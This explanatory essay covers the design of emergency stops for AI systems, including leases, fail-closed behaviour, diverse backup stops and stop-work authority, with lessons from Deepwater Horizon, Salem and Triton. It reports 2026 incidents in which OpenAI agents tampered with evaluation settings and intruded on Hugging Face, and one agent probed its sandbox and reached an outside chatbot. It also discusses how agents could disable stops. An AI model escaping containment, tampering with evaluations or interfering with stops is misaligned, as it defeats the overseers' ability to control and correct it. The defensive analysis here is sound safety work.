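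Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, has called for a more selective approach. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports his warning that future AI infrastructure will need real-time kill switches built into the hardware. Dataconomy's *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (2025) dates the proposal to September 2025. A switch on each server or chip could halt one machine without cutting power to the whole room, and a model that had gained control of the operating system might still be unable to interfere with the switch.

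Whether such a switch would be independent depends on how the stop order reaches it. A wire from a button would work without the cluster's software. An order sent over the cluster's network and approved by its login service would depend on the same systems as the other software stops, even if a chip carried it out. Control Room, which OpenAI announced about 14 months after Ho's proposal, enforces its stop in software.

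### How the cuts compare

The order in the table is approximate. For instance, canceling an agent's credentials protects an email account better than deleting one copy of the agent does, but it has no effect on a training run that uses no outside services. The times do not include how long it takes to notice a problem and decide to act.

| What staff cut | What must still work | How fast it acts | What keeps running | Main cost |
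|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | The chat channel, the workload and the model's obedience | At the agent's next step, if at all | Everything, if the agent ignores it | None, but it may warn the agent |
| Check in the workload's code | The workload, up to the point of the check | At the next check | Other jobs, and programs the agent started elsewhere | Every team has to build and maintain it |
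| Settings flag | The delivery system for settings, and code that reads the flag | Seconds to days | Every part of the program that the flag does not control | Developers have to plan each switch in advance |
| Job, through cluster administration | Login, the control plane and the machine's operating system | About 30 seconds by default in Kubernetes, or less by force | Programs outside the cluster, and any copy that restarts | May halt other services on the same cluster |
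| Output from the inference engine | The operator's route to the stop service, and an unaltered engine | Up to 35 seconds with Control Room | The workload's own code, and scripts it has started | A check on every request, and a halt to all research if the service fails |
| Credentials | The services that issue and check them | At once, or when the current pass expires | The model, the workload and some open connections | Breaks other programs that share the credentials |
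| Network | A switch or firewall that staff can reach | Seconds, once someone reaches it | Anything that needs only its own machine | Cuts off other services, possibly including safety checks |
| Electrical power | A switch between the batteries and the machines, and a person beside it | At once, when someone operates it | Copies in other rooms or data centers | Halts everything on the circuit and loses unsaved work |

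## Deciding what happens when the stop loses contact

Almost every way of cutting off an AI system depends on an order arriving. If the cable between the operator and the machine breaks, the order can't get through and the machine keeps running. A designer can avoid this by making the machine run only while it keeps receiving a permission signal, so that a broken cable stops it.

A train driver has to hold down a dead man's handle or pedal while the train is moving, and letting go applies the brakes. Because the train needs the driver's continuous permission to keep moving, it stops if the driver collapses and cannot order a stop. The hard-wired stop on a factory machine uses the same principle, so a power failure or a cut wire has the same effect as pressing the button.

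Something other than the driver can keep a steady signal going. In January 2003 a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the train derailed on a curve at high speed, killing seven people. The train had a dead man's pedal, but the weight of the driver's legs apparently held it down. A system common on European railways requires the driver to hold a pedal down for 30 seconds, release it briefly and press it again, which an unconscious driver could not keep doing. If the driver misses a release, the train makes an emergency stop.

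### How a lease works

Software can do the same with a lease, which is permission to run that expires unless renewed. A service called the controller issues the lease, and the inference engine produces no output for a job without a current lease for it.

Suppose each lease lasts 30 seconds and the engine requests a new one every 10 seconds. A job starts at noon, and the controller issues a lease that expires at 12:00:30. The engine renews it at 12:00:10 and 12:00:20, which extends it to 12:00:50. At 12:00:21 an operator orders the job to stop, and the controller records the order.

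If the network is working, the controller rejects the engine's next request at 12:00:30, and the engine stops serving the job nine seconds after the order. If the network has failed, the engine gets no reply and keeps serving the job until the lease expires at 12:00:50. It then refuses all further requests, so the job halts 29 seconds after the order without any message reaching the engine.

Expiry blocks new requests, but a request that is already running may continue. The longest time to halt is therefore

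time left on the lease + longest request already running

If the engine begins a four-minute answer at 12:00:49, the model keeps writing until 12:04:49, almost four and a half minutes after the order. An engine that also checks the lease every second while the model writes would reduce the delay to about 30 seconds.

The formula holds only if the engine counts the 30 seconds from when it sent its request. If it counted from when the reply arrived, a reply delayed a minute in the network would add a minute to the lease. The engine also needs a timer that nobody can set back, or an agent with control of the machine's clock could extend its own permission.

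### How long a lease should last

A longer lease protects work from short faults in the controller. In the example, the engine has 20 to 30 seconds left on its lease when it loses contact. If it retries often, an outage shorter than 20 seconds interrupts no jobs, but one longer than 30 seconds halts them all.

The same delay gives a misbehaving system more time. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, it would produce 3,500 tokens in 35 seconds, the maximum delay for OpenAI's Control Room, and 1,200 agents would produce 4.2 million. If a command to delete a folder takes 50 tokens, each agent could issue up to 70 such commands in that time, although real agents spend much of their time waiting for commands to finish.

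The table shows how the trade-off changes with the length of the lease, assuming that engines renew a lease when a third of it has passed and keep checking it while the model generates output.

| Length of lease | Outages that interrupt nothing | Most that 1,200 agents could write before it expires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Up to about 3 seconds | 0.6 million tokens |
| 30 seconds | Up to 20 seconds | 3.6 million tokens |
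| 5 minutes | Up to 3 minutes 20 seconds | 36 million tokens |
| 1 hour | Up to 40 minutes | 432 million tokens |

Serious faults can last much longer than a 30-second lease. The control plane fault that OpenAI reported in July 2025 disrupted ChatGPT's search function for about 35 minutes. If a stop controller failed for that long, only a lease like the one-hour one would keep jobs running, and the agents could write hundreds of millions of tokens in that time. It makes more sense to choose a lease that covers restarts and brief network faults, and to address long outages by making the controller more reliable.

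OpenAI could eliminate Control Room's delay by no longer letting engines store permissions, but then even a one-second fault in the controller would interrupt research. It could instead have the controller send stop orders to the engines immediately, while the engines keep a short lease in case an order gets lost. An ordinary stop would then take about a second, and only a stop during a network fault would take the full length of the lease.

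### What failing closed costs

A controller that fails closed halts all work whenever it is down for longer than the lease. A controller with 99.9 percent uptime is down for about 8.8 hours a year, and one with 99.99 percent uptime is down for about 53 minutes.

How much work this halts depends on how the downtime is divided. If the 53 minutes consist of 200 faults lasting about 16 seconds each, a 30-second lease outlasts every fault and nothing halts. A single 53-minute fault would halt everything for more than 52 minutes. Restarting also takes time, so a one-minute halt may delay a large training run by much more than a minute.

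Even 8.8 hours is only 0.1 percent of a year. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company also paused some training for two weeks, or 336 hours, while it strengthened its safeguards. For a laboratory that accepts overhead and delays of this size, the downtime from failing closed is a weak argument for letting research continue without a working stop.

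Failing closed also changes who benefits from an attack on the controller. An agent trying to avoid a halt has a reason to take the controller down if the engines fail open, but would only halt itself if they fail closed. However, failing closed gives an outsider who wants to disrupt the company a single service to attack, so the controller needs strong protection from the public internet.

### When the missing signal should come from a person

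A lease does not help operators who are locked out of a healthy controller, because the controller will keep renewing it. Operators can also have access but not use it. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research agents reached an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a reviewer acknowledged it about three minutes after that. The training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, CIOL reports. OpenAI said the run "did not stop automatically as expected", which left people unsure whether it should have stopped, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

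Under OpenAI's rule, a run should be stopped if nobody rules out a false alarm within 30 minutes, but a person still has to stop it. A lease could enforce the limit. An alert would limit the job's remaining permission to 30 minutes, and the job would halt unless someone cleared the alert. In September this would have ended the run about two hours earlier, without anyone having to work out whether the monitor should already have stopped it.

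A laboratory could go further and require its operators to confirm every hour that they can reach the controller, with all jobs halting if nobody does. That means 8,760 confirmations a year, so missing one in 1,000 would cause about nine unnecessary halts. Staff would also be tempted to write a script that confirms for them, which would defeat the purpose just as the driver's legs did at Waterfall. A reasonable compromise might be to sound an alarm after a missed confirmation and halt only the riskiest jobs if nobody responds.

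### The automatic backup on the Deepwater Horizon

A stop triggered by the loss of a signal still depends on the equipment that carries out the halt. The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had such a stop on April 20, 2010, when oil and gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) examines why the stop did not seal the well.

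The rig's last defense was its blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. One of these, the blind shear ram, had blades that could cut through the drill pipe and then seal the well. Either of two control pods on the stack, one blue and one yellow, could close the ram on its own. The rig normally supplied the pods with electricity, hydraulic pressure and commands.

When someone on the rig pressed the emergency disconnect button, it was supposed to signal the pods to close the shear ram and release the rig from the well. Once the crew had armed the automatic backup, which the industry calls a deadman, it would close the ram without a signal if the pods simultaneously lost contact with each other and lost power, communication and hydraulic pressure from the rig.

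The first explosions came at about 9:49 pm. Between 9:52 and 9:56 a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button, but there was no sign that it had any effect. The explosions had probably cut the lines it needed, which would also have created the conditions for the deadman to act.

However, the deadman needed electricity to close the ram. An electric valve had to open to let in hydraulic fluid from pressurized bottles on the seabed, and without the rig, batteries in the pods had to power that valve. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires had probably falsely indicated that the rig's power and communication had failed. The pod responded by running on its 27-volt battery, which went flat before the accident and left the pod unable to open its valve.

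The yellow pod had a different wiring fault. Its valve had two magnetic coils, so that if one failed the other could still open it. But the valve was miswired, so the coils would work against each other and keep it shut if both received current. By luck, a separate 9-volt battery needed to activate one of the coils was failing, and it probably could not work in the cold water near the seabed. The other coil opened the valve on its own. If a technician had replaced the weak battery before the accident, the yellow pod would probably have failed too.

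The ram closed but did not seal the well. Pressure had bent the drill pipe to one side, so the blades cut only part of it. The crew had already stopped the flow at about 9:47 by closing another valve around the pipe. When the shear ram punctured the pipe, oil and gas began to flow again. The crew's seal might not have lasted on a burning rig, but the automatic stop appears to have ended that seal within minutes.

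Investigators disagree about when the ram closed. It may not have closed until April 22, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers April 20 more likely, based on test results that most earlier investigations lacked, but says the evidence cannot rule out every alternative.

Neither US regulations nor industry guidance required anyone to test the deadman. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that a fault would first show when the system failed in an emergency. A simple test could have missed the faults, because the ram would close if either pod worked. The manufacturer's procedure tests each of the pods' four computers separately and would have revealed the faulty wiring in both pods.

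A lease has fewer dependencies than the deadman if the engine only has to withhold output when the lease expires. A watchdog, a program that kills a job when it stops receiving a signal, is more like the deadman because it has to be running and needs permission to kill the job. But a lease still depends on a timer and on the expiry check being enabled. An engine that renews its lease every 10 seconds does so 8,640 times a day, and none of those renewals tests whether it would withhold output after the lease expired. If an agent uses outside services, those services can check for expiry. A storage service that rejects expired passes will shut the agent out regardless of what has happened to the agent's own machine.

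### When stopping is the greater danger

Some AI systems could also do harm by stopping. Suppose a model balances the electricity supply on a grid or warns nurses that a patient is getting worse. If it halted because a controller in another city had failed, it could injure people whom the model itself had not endangered. Aircraft designers have the same problem, because an engine should not shut down in flight when it loses contact with the cockpit. They therefore use several engines, each with its own controls and fuel supply.

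Designers can compare the two kinds of harm. Let *H* be the harm from an hour without the system, *U* the harm from an hour in which it misbehaves and nobody can stop it, and *p* the chance that it needs stopping while it is out of contact. Failing open does less harm on average if

*H* > *p* × *U*

If an hour of unchecked misbehavior would be 100 times as harmful as an hour of downtime, failing open is better only when *p* is below 1 percent. A value that low may be realistic for a model that cannot affect its own infrastructure, but it is much less likely for an agent that could cut the connection itself, because the loss of contact may be a sign of misbehavior.

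This suggests that a system should fail open only if a sudden halt would endanger people before anyone could take over its work, and only if the system cannot cause the loss of contact itself. A model that runs a power grid and has administrator rights over its own network meets the first condition but not the second. Its operators should remove those rights before they let it fail open.

Research jobs rarely meet even the first condition, so making Control Room fail closed was a fairly easy decision for OpenAI. Public services are harder to judge. An outage only inconveniences most users, but a few may have built the model into something that people's safety depends on, and the company running the model may not know who they are.

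A system that fails open needs another way to be stopped that does not use the lost connection. This could be a hand-operated switch, with a person beside it who gets an alarm as soon as contact fails. The system should also lose some powers until contact returns. The hospital model could still display warnings but not change a drug dose, and the grid model could make small adjustments within fixed limits but not disconnect a power station.

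Other protections matter more while the stop is out of reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxing, which confines a model to a restricted environment, along with alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Sandboxing can keep working when contact fails, but monitoring helps only if its alerts use a different connection.

Failing open also needs a time limit. If nurses need 15 minutes to take over from the hospital model, it could run for 15 minutes without contact and then stop. This is a longer lease, with its length based on how quickly people can take over. If the nurses could not take over at all, the hospital would need a backup for the model before it could safely use any emergency stop.

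## Adding a second stop that works differently and lies out of reach

Even a carefully designed emergency stop can fail, so operators need a second way to halt the system. A copy of the first stop is the easiest to add and helps when a single part breaks, but it has the same design faults, and the same staff usually maintain it. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, two identical safety devices failed together twice in one week in February 1983. The operators could still shut the reactor down because their manual switch worked slightly differently.

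### The Salem failures

Salem's reactors stop when control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the nuclear reaction, drop into the core. Electricity supplied through two circuit breakers in series holds the rods up. If either breaker opens, the rods lose power and fall.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage coil released a latch when its current stopped, while the shunt coil opened the breaker when it received current. On the day of the second failure, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned other plants about a weakness in this design. Its *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) explains that the automatic protection system acted only on the undervoltage coil, but the manual switch acted on both.

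On February 22, one of the reactors was starting up at 20 percent power when it lost an electrical supply, which disrupted the flow of water to its steam generators. When the water level fell too low, the protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. The shift supervisor had ordered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back first, but the reactor still shut down about 3 seconds after the automatic signal, according to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

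The two events were so close together that nobody noticed the automatic shutdown had failed, and the plant restarted the reactor. On February 25, at 12 percent power, the water level fell too low again and both breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down by hand. They were responding to their instrument readings of the plant, and took about half an hour to realize that the protection system had failed. Staff discovered the first failure a day later, when they reread a computer printout in response to questions from the NRC.

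The NRC's safety evaluation, *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), explains the 25-second delay. The operators distrusted the alarm panel because it and the panels beside it had had problems before, so they checked other instruments first. Some also did not know whether a red light meant that the protection system had ordered a shutdown or that the breakers had opened. In the worst case the NRC analyzed, operators had about a minute and a half to disconnect the turbine before the pressure could exceed the reactor's design limits. The NRC later estimated that the two failures together had created about a 1 in 200 chance of core damage.

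The undervoltage devices stuck mainly because of wear, worsened by poor lubrication and maintenance. Westinghouse, which supplied the breakers, had recommended in 1974 that plants initially clean and inspect them every six months. Salem had done no preventive maintenance on them since their installation. After single breakers failed at its other reactor in August 1982 and January 1983, staff cleaned and lubricated the devices, but the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, so nobody reviewed its quality. Both breakers worked on February 20, two days before they failed together.

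The manual switch worked because it sent current to the shunt coils, which did not depend on the sticking latches. But the shunt coils opened the same two breakers, so a breaker that had jammed internally would have defeated both methods. The plant's safety analysis did not rely on the shunt coils, and the NRC did not require them to meet its standards for safety equipment.

The NRC's later analysis suggests that a copy adds little protection. It assumes that a single breaker fails to open 1.5 times in 1,000. If two breakers failed independently, both would fail about twice in a million. But the analysis assumes a 19 percent chance that the second breaker fails once the first has failed, so both fail about 280 times in a million. It also assumes that the operators fail to shut the reactor down one time in ten. That makes them much less reliable than a breaker, yet they reduce the remaining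 risk by a factor of ten, while the second breaker reduces it by a factor of only about five. These numbers are modeling assumptions, but they show why adding a mediocre stop that works differently can reduce risk more than adding a copy of an excellent one.

### The rules that followed

In July 1983 the NRC required plants with reactors made by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox to connect the automatic signal to the shunt coils as well. Plants also had to separately test their different ways of triggering a shutdown, according to the NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*. An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is a foreseeable disturbance, such as a loss of feedwater, followed by a failure of the automatic shutdown.

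A year later the NRC adopted a broader rule, 10 CFR 50.62. Its current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, sets different requirements for different reactors:

- Pressurized water reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must have a second automatic shutdown system. It must be independent of the first and use different equipment, from the output of the sensors to the cut in the control rods' power.
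- Boiling water reactors must have a second system for inserting the rods. They must also be able to inject water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, so that they can shut down even if the rods do not move.
- All pressurized water reactors must have separate equipment that starts the backup feedwater and disconnects the turbine. This does not insert the rods, but it limits the harm if they stay up.

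Westinghouse made Salem's reactors, so the rule does not require them to have a second shutdown system. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) explains that NRC staff wanted to extend the requirement to Westinghouse reactors, but the rule in force in August 2026 still leaves them out. The NRC had judged that the benefit for these reactors would only slightly exceed the cost.

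The staff paper also gives the case against any new rule. Existing shutdown systems already met approved standards and had duplicate parts, so the NRC could deal individually with plants that had trouble instead of making the whole industry spend about $525 million. The staff replied that duplicate parts protect against separate failures but not against shared ones like the failure that had just occurred at Salem.

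W. Kerr raised a harder objection at an NRC meeting in June 1983, asking how a second system would fix a failure that came from poor maintenance and poor management. A second system would not fix the management, but it could keep poor maintenance from being fatal if its parts aged differently from those of the first. However, a crew that neglected one system might well neglect both. A company that adds a second stop should therefore consider giving it to a different team, with its own maintenance schedule.

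The NRC also had to decide how different a second system must be. The NRC's *Reduction of Risk from Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS) Events* (1984) says that buying breakers from different manufacturers is not enough, and that the second system's logic needs its own power supply. Tests after the Salem failures support the point about breakers. According to the NRC, other plants reported slow or stuck breakers in March 1983, including two models that Salem did not use. The NRC (1990) rejected an appeal from owners of boiling water reactors after the Brunswick plant built its second system with electronic units similar to those in its first.

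The NRC was more lenient about quality. It did not require duplicate parts in the second system or proof that the system could survive an earthquake, because an earthquake, a routine disturbance and a failure of the first system were unlikely to happen together. Similarly, an AI company's second stop does not need to be as sophisticated as its first.

The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* reviewed the results in 2003. The second shutdown system had made the electrical part of the shutdown about ten times more reliable in the reactors that had to install it, and no US reactor's protection system had failed completely since 1984. However, the review cannot show that the rule prevented such a failure. Westinghouse reactors had only one such failure, at Salem, in about 10,000 demands, so years without another would be likely even without the rule.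 Plants had also reduced their automatic shutdowns from about four per reactor each year to one every two years, which gave the equipment fewer chances to fail.

### Manual controls for digital systems

Copies of a program share its bugs, so the NRC has had a policy on shared faults in digital protection systems since 1993. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) sets out the revised version, which the Commission approved in May 2023.

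The policy requires the main control room to have manual controls for the most important safety functions. These controls must be independent of the digital system and different enough from it that the same fault is unlikely to disable both. They do not have to be hard-wired, and a plant may propose another arrangement that is equally safe.

The control room must also have independent displays. An operator whose screen wrongly shows that a reactor has shut down has no reason to press the button. An AI laboratory has the same problem if its only evidence that a job has stopped comes from the service that was supposed to stop it. An electricity meter or network traffic counter that the service does not control could show whether the machines are still busy.

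### A second stop for an AI system

Suppose a laboratory's first stop works like OpenAI's Control Room, so that the inference engines reject requests from a halted job. The table compares four possible second stops.

| Second stop | What it shares with the first | A failure it would survive | A failure it would not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the permission service in another data center | The program, and the check in the engine | A fire at the first data center | A bug in the program, or an engine without the check |
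| Deleting the job through cluster administration | Often the login service and the machines' operating system | An engine without the check | Overloaded cluster administration |
| Switching off the machine's network port through separate equipment | The building and its power supply | Faulty software anywhere on the cluster | Harm that the agent can do on its own machine |
| Hand-operated power switch | The building and the people who can enter it | Faulty or altered software of any kind | A copy of the agent in another room |

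The copy resembles Salem's second breaker. Deleting the job resembles the shunt coil, because it works differently from the first stop but may rely on some of the same equipment. The network and power cuts are closer to boron, because they work even if the engine doesn't respond to commands, just as boron works even if the control rods don't move.

A laboratory could use the first stop for nearly everything, since it can halt one job without disturbing others, and cut the network or power only if the first stop fails.

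### When an intruder can reach the stop

Two stops that work differently protect a company from accidents, but an intruder can disable both if the same stolen account controls them. In 2017, intruders installed software called Triton in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the plant's ordinary controls, as IEC 61511 requires, and were meant to shut the plant down before a dangerous condition could cause an explosion or a release of toxic gas.

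US prosecutors charged a Russian government researcher in 2021 and made the case public in 2022. They allege that the intruders designed Triton to keep the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The attack failed because Triton mistakenly caused a fault in the controllers, which safely shut down the plant, once in June and again in August. Staff reportedly took the first shutdown for an equipment failure. Like Salem's operators, they understood the problem only after it happened a second time.

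Each controller also had a physical key switch that could block changes to its program. According to FireEye, the security firm that investigated, somebody had left the switch in the position that allowed changes. The switch might have kept the intruders out, but it depended on somebody turning the key back after every repair.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that some agents had gained access to its own research computers and changed evaluation settings. If an emergency stop had stored its list of halted jobs on those computers, or read its settings from them, agents could have altered the list or the settings too.

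The agents could have endangered the stop even without trying to avoid a shutdown. Fortune reported that they were trying to get the answers to the test they were taking, while the evaluation group METR later judged that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored it. An agent with either goal might disable a stop because it was in the way, or by accident while changing something else. The stop has to be out of reach before an intrusion, because agents working at this speed would leave staff little time to change passwords after noticing it.

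### Keeping the stop out of reach

The accounts and keys that control a stop should work only for the stop, and no other company account should give access to it. A laboratory also needs to separate permission to use the stop from permission to change it. Many people may need to halt a job quickly, but almost nobody needs to edit the stop's program urgently. Changing the program could require two people and a physical key, and an alarm could sound until somebody turns the key back. Such an alarm might have alerted staff to the open lock in Saudi Arabia.

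Workloads should have no write access to the stop, including its program, settings, clock, logs and list of halted jobs. This is hard to ensure because write access can be indirect. An agent that writes software might edit a shared component that the stop's program uses, and the next routine update would carry the change into the stop. The stop therefore needs its own copy of the code, its own build machine and human review of every update.

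The laboratory should judge what its agents can reach together as well as what each can reach alone. Some of the agents that entered OpenAI's research computers had built on other agents' work. Ten jobs with individually harmless permissions could be dangerous together if one can leave a password where another can read it.

Operators still need to know whether the stop is ready and whether it has acted. It is safest for the stop to send its status without being able to receive anything. A data diode does this with an optical fiber that has a light source at the stop's end and only a light sensor at the other, so no message can travel back. An agent that took over the status screen could still show false information, but it could not reach the stop through the connection.

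A permission service like Control Room has to receive requests from the engines, so it cannot be completely one-way. Its designers can limit the danger by having it accept only requests in one short, fixed format, such as a job's identifier. A hand-operated network or power switch needs no incoming messages, which is another reason to use one as the second stop.

The final stop should require a person to be physically present, and no software should be able to prevent or reverse the power cut. A remotely controlled breaker, even one with a handle, does not meet this requirement if someone with the right password can close it again over the network. The drawback is delay, since getting someone to the switch at a remote data center may take hours unless the company keeps staff there.

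### What another stop costs

Adding stops makes it more likely that at least one works in an emergency, but also more likely that one halts the system when it should not. NRC guidance on digital systems warns that a shared fault can either block a safety function or trigger it for no reason.

Suppose each of two independent stops fails in 1 emergency out of 100 and halts the system by mistake once a year. If either can halt the system alone, both fail in only 1 emergency out of 10,000, but there are two mistaken halts a year. If both must trigger to halt the system, mistaken halts nearly disappear, but the pair fails in about 2 emergencies out of 100, which is worse than a single stop. A company could instead install three stops and halt the system when any two trigger. That arrangement fails in about 3 emergencies out of 10,000 and causes few mistaken halts, but it needs a device to combine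 the stops' signals, and that device can also fail.

Spurious stops also affect how people behave. Salem's operators hesitated on February 25 partly because they had learned from faulty alarms to check every warning. Staff who have seen a stop halt three healthy training runs may delay using it on a dangerous one, or ask someone to disconnect the stop.

The NRC's experience suggests that careful design can keep the problem small. It had expected spurious shutdowns from the new equipment at 102 reactors to cost $212 million in replacement electricity, but the 2003 review put the cost at $24 million. However, reactors change slowly and their operators train for years. A stop on an AI cluster that engineers modify every day could misfire more often.

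A hand-operated second stop mostly avoids this problem, because no monitor can trigger it by mistake. The laboratory can then use automatic triggers only for the first stop, which halts a single job. But the second stop does nothing until somebody realizes that the first has failed, so it needs an independent display beside it.

Each stop also has to be defended, because an outsider who gained control of a network or power cutoff could halt every customer's service at once. A third or fourth stop may therefore not be worth adding if it can be operated remotely. A switch behind a locked door adds less risk, since an attacker would have to enter the building.

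Staff should also investigate every stop that nobody ordered, even if the system restarts normally. Triton's first shutdown looked like an ordinary equipment fault, and the intruders stayed inside the plant for about two more months, until a second shutdown exposed them.

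## Deciding who may stop the system and who may restart it

A working stop is useless if the people who could use it are unsure whether they are allowed to. When Salem's automatic shutdown failed for the second time, its operators shut the reactor down by hand within 25 seconds. When an automatic stop failed at OpenAI on September 20, 2026, staff took about two and a half hours to halt a training run.

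### OpenAI's incident of September 20, 2026

The agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, without access to the live internet. When its search tools returned nothing useful, it began to test its network restrictions without being asked. It found a gap and questioned a public chatbot through it.

Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives a timeline from OpenAI's own report. The chatbot's first answer arrived at 9:50. A monitor raised its highest alert at 10:02, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but staff had to stop it by hand at 12:34.

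Other accounts differ slightly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) puts the alert "within 15 minutes", and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* at about 15 minutes. Both have a person responding three minutes later. By Infobae's times, 15 minutes is the gap between the chatbot's first answer and the reviewer's response, so the other two may have confused the alert with the response. News reports also differ on whether the two and a half hours began with the alert or with the reviewer's response, but that changes the total by only three minutes, from 152 to 149.

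TechSpot's headline says that OpenAI's kill switch failed. This is true only of the automatic stop, since nothing suggests that the manual one failed once somebody used it. Because the run had not stopped automatically, staff were unsure whether it should stop at all. It is unclear whether the reviewer had the authority to stop the run or was waiting for somebody who did.

People who expect a machine to halt a dangerous run may take its inaction as a sign that the run is safe. Salem's operators avoided this mistake because they acted on their instrument readings, without knowing what the automatic system had done.

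The agent seems to have done little harm. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it asked the chatbot for the capital of France as a test and then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen included clues from its task, and four asked for ways to reach more of the internet. OpenAI called the incident much less severe than some earlier ones. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, considers it significant because it was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since tightening its security in August.

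OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. Monitoring did detect one, but neither assumption covered what staff would do next.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI already had a rule for that. Under the version it published in August 2026, alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries go to its safety, security and research teams, which are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, according to Help Net Security. It presumably covered this run, because OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing work on its most capable models. If the 30 minutes began when the reviewer saw the alert, staff should have paused the run by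 10:35.

The rule rightly requires staff to have evidence to let a run continue, but not to pause it. However, the published version gives the decision to three teams without naming a person, so each team could reasonably assume that another was dealing with the alert.

The rule also relies on staff to recognize a false alarm. Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and that its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. OpenAI had also misread some alerts, assuming that an agent had not left the restricted environment because it had failed to retrieve the information it was searching for. A team that made this mistake could dismiss a real alert within 30 minutes and still comply with the rule. Defining a false alarm in advance would help. For a network boundary, the test could be whether any request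 left the restricted environment, regardless of what came back.

After the incident, OpenAI revised its procedures for intervening. Letting monitors order stops through Control Room saves time when it works, but the automatic part failed in September, so staff still need an instruction for when an automatic stop doesn't happen. The simplest is for anyone who notices that a stop is overdue to stop the run by hand immediately.

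Legislators have focused on the stop mechanism. On the day OpenAI published its report, Julie Menin, who leads the New York City Council, proposed requiring an off switch in every AI system sold in the city, with fines of $25,000 per violation. Senator Kennedy has compared the switch in his bill to the cord on a jet ski, which cuts the engine if the rider falls off. Infobae objects that OpenAI already had such a switch, and that the slow part was deciding to use it. A jet ski's cord works without anyone making that decision, but the automatic stop that was OpenAI's closest equivalent failed.

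### Letting anyone stop the work

Offshore drilling regulation is clearer about who may stop work. A US rule adopted in 2013 gives everyone who works on an offshore oil or gas facility, including contractors, the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger. *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines this as a danger that someone could reasonably expect to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Workers have a responsibility as well as a right to stop such work, and the rule forbids reprisals.

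Anyone who receives an order to stop must obey immediately. The person in charge of the work then makes sure it stops in an orderly and safe way, so a newly hired technician can halt a job without knowing how to shut it down.

Restarting is much more restricted. Only the person with "ultimate work authority" can decide that the danger has passed, and the company has to record the decision in writing. Everyone on the facility must always know who holds that authority, including when it passes to somebody else. If several facilities are working together, one person must hold it for the whole operation. Companies have to teach the stop-work procedure to new staff and go over it at every safety meeting.

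An AI laboratory could adopt nearly all of this, but it would need a trigger other than imminent danger of death. An agent asking a chatbot about France does not appear to threaten anyone's life, and by the time an agent does, it may be too late. A better trigger would be that the agent has reached something it was barred from reaching, because staff can check this without predicting what the agent will do next.

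Toyota's line-stop cord is a more famous example. Pulling it lights a lamp and calls a team leader while the line keeps moving. The leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to help solve the problem and pull the cord again. Otherwise the line stops at the next "fixed position", the point where workers finish one cycle of their tasks. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) gives this account, drawing on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, to correct the popular story that any worker can halt the whole factory by pulling the cord. Toyota's own 1992 booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*, describes the same arrangement.

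Liker and Meier describe a layout in which only one segment of the line stops, while small buffers between segments keep the others supplied for up to about ten minutes. Toyota UK writes that the entire line pauses at its Burnaston plant, so either the plants differ or one of the descriptions is imprecise.

The cord is a useful model for handling alerts, although it is not an emergency stop as defined here, because it delays the halt on purpose. If nobody solves the problem in time, the line stops without anyone making another decision. A lease that expired 30 minutes after an alert would give an AI laboratory the same default.

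Toyota also makes sure that somebody comes. Mark Graban of Lean Blog has seen hospitals set up "stop the line" systems for patient safety that sent reports to an email inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

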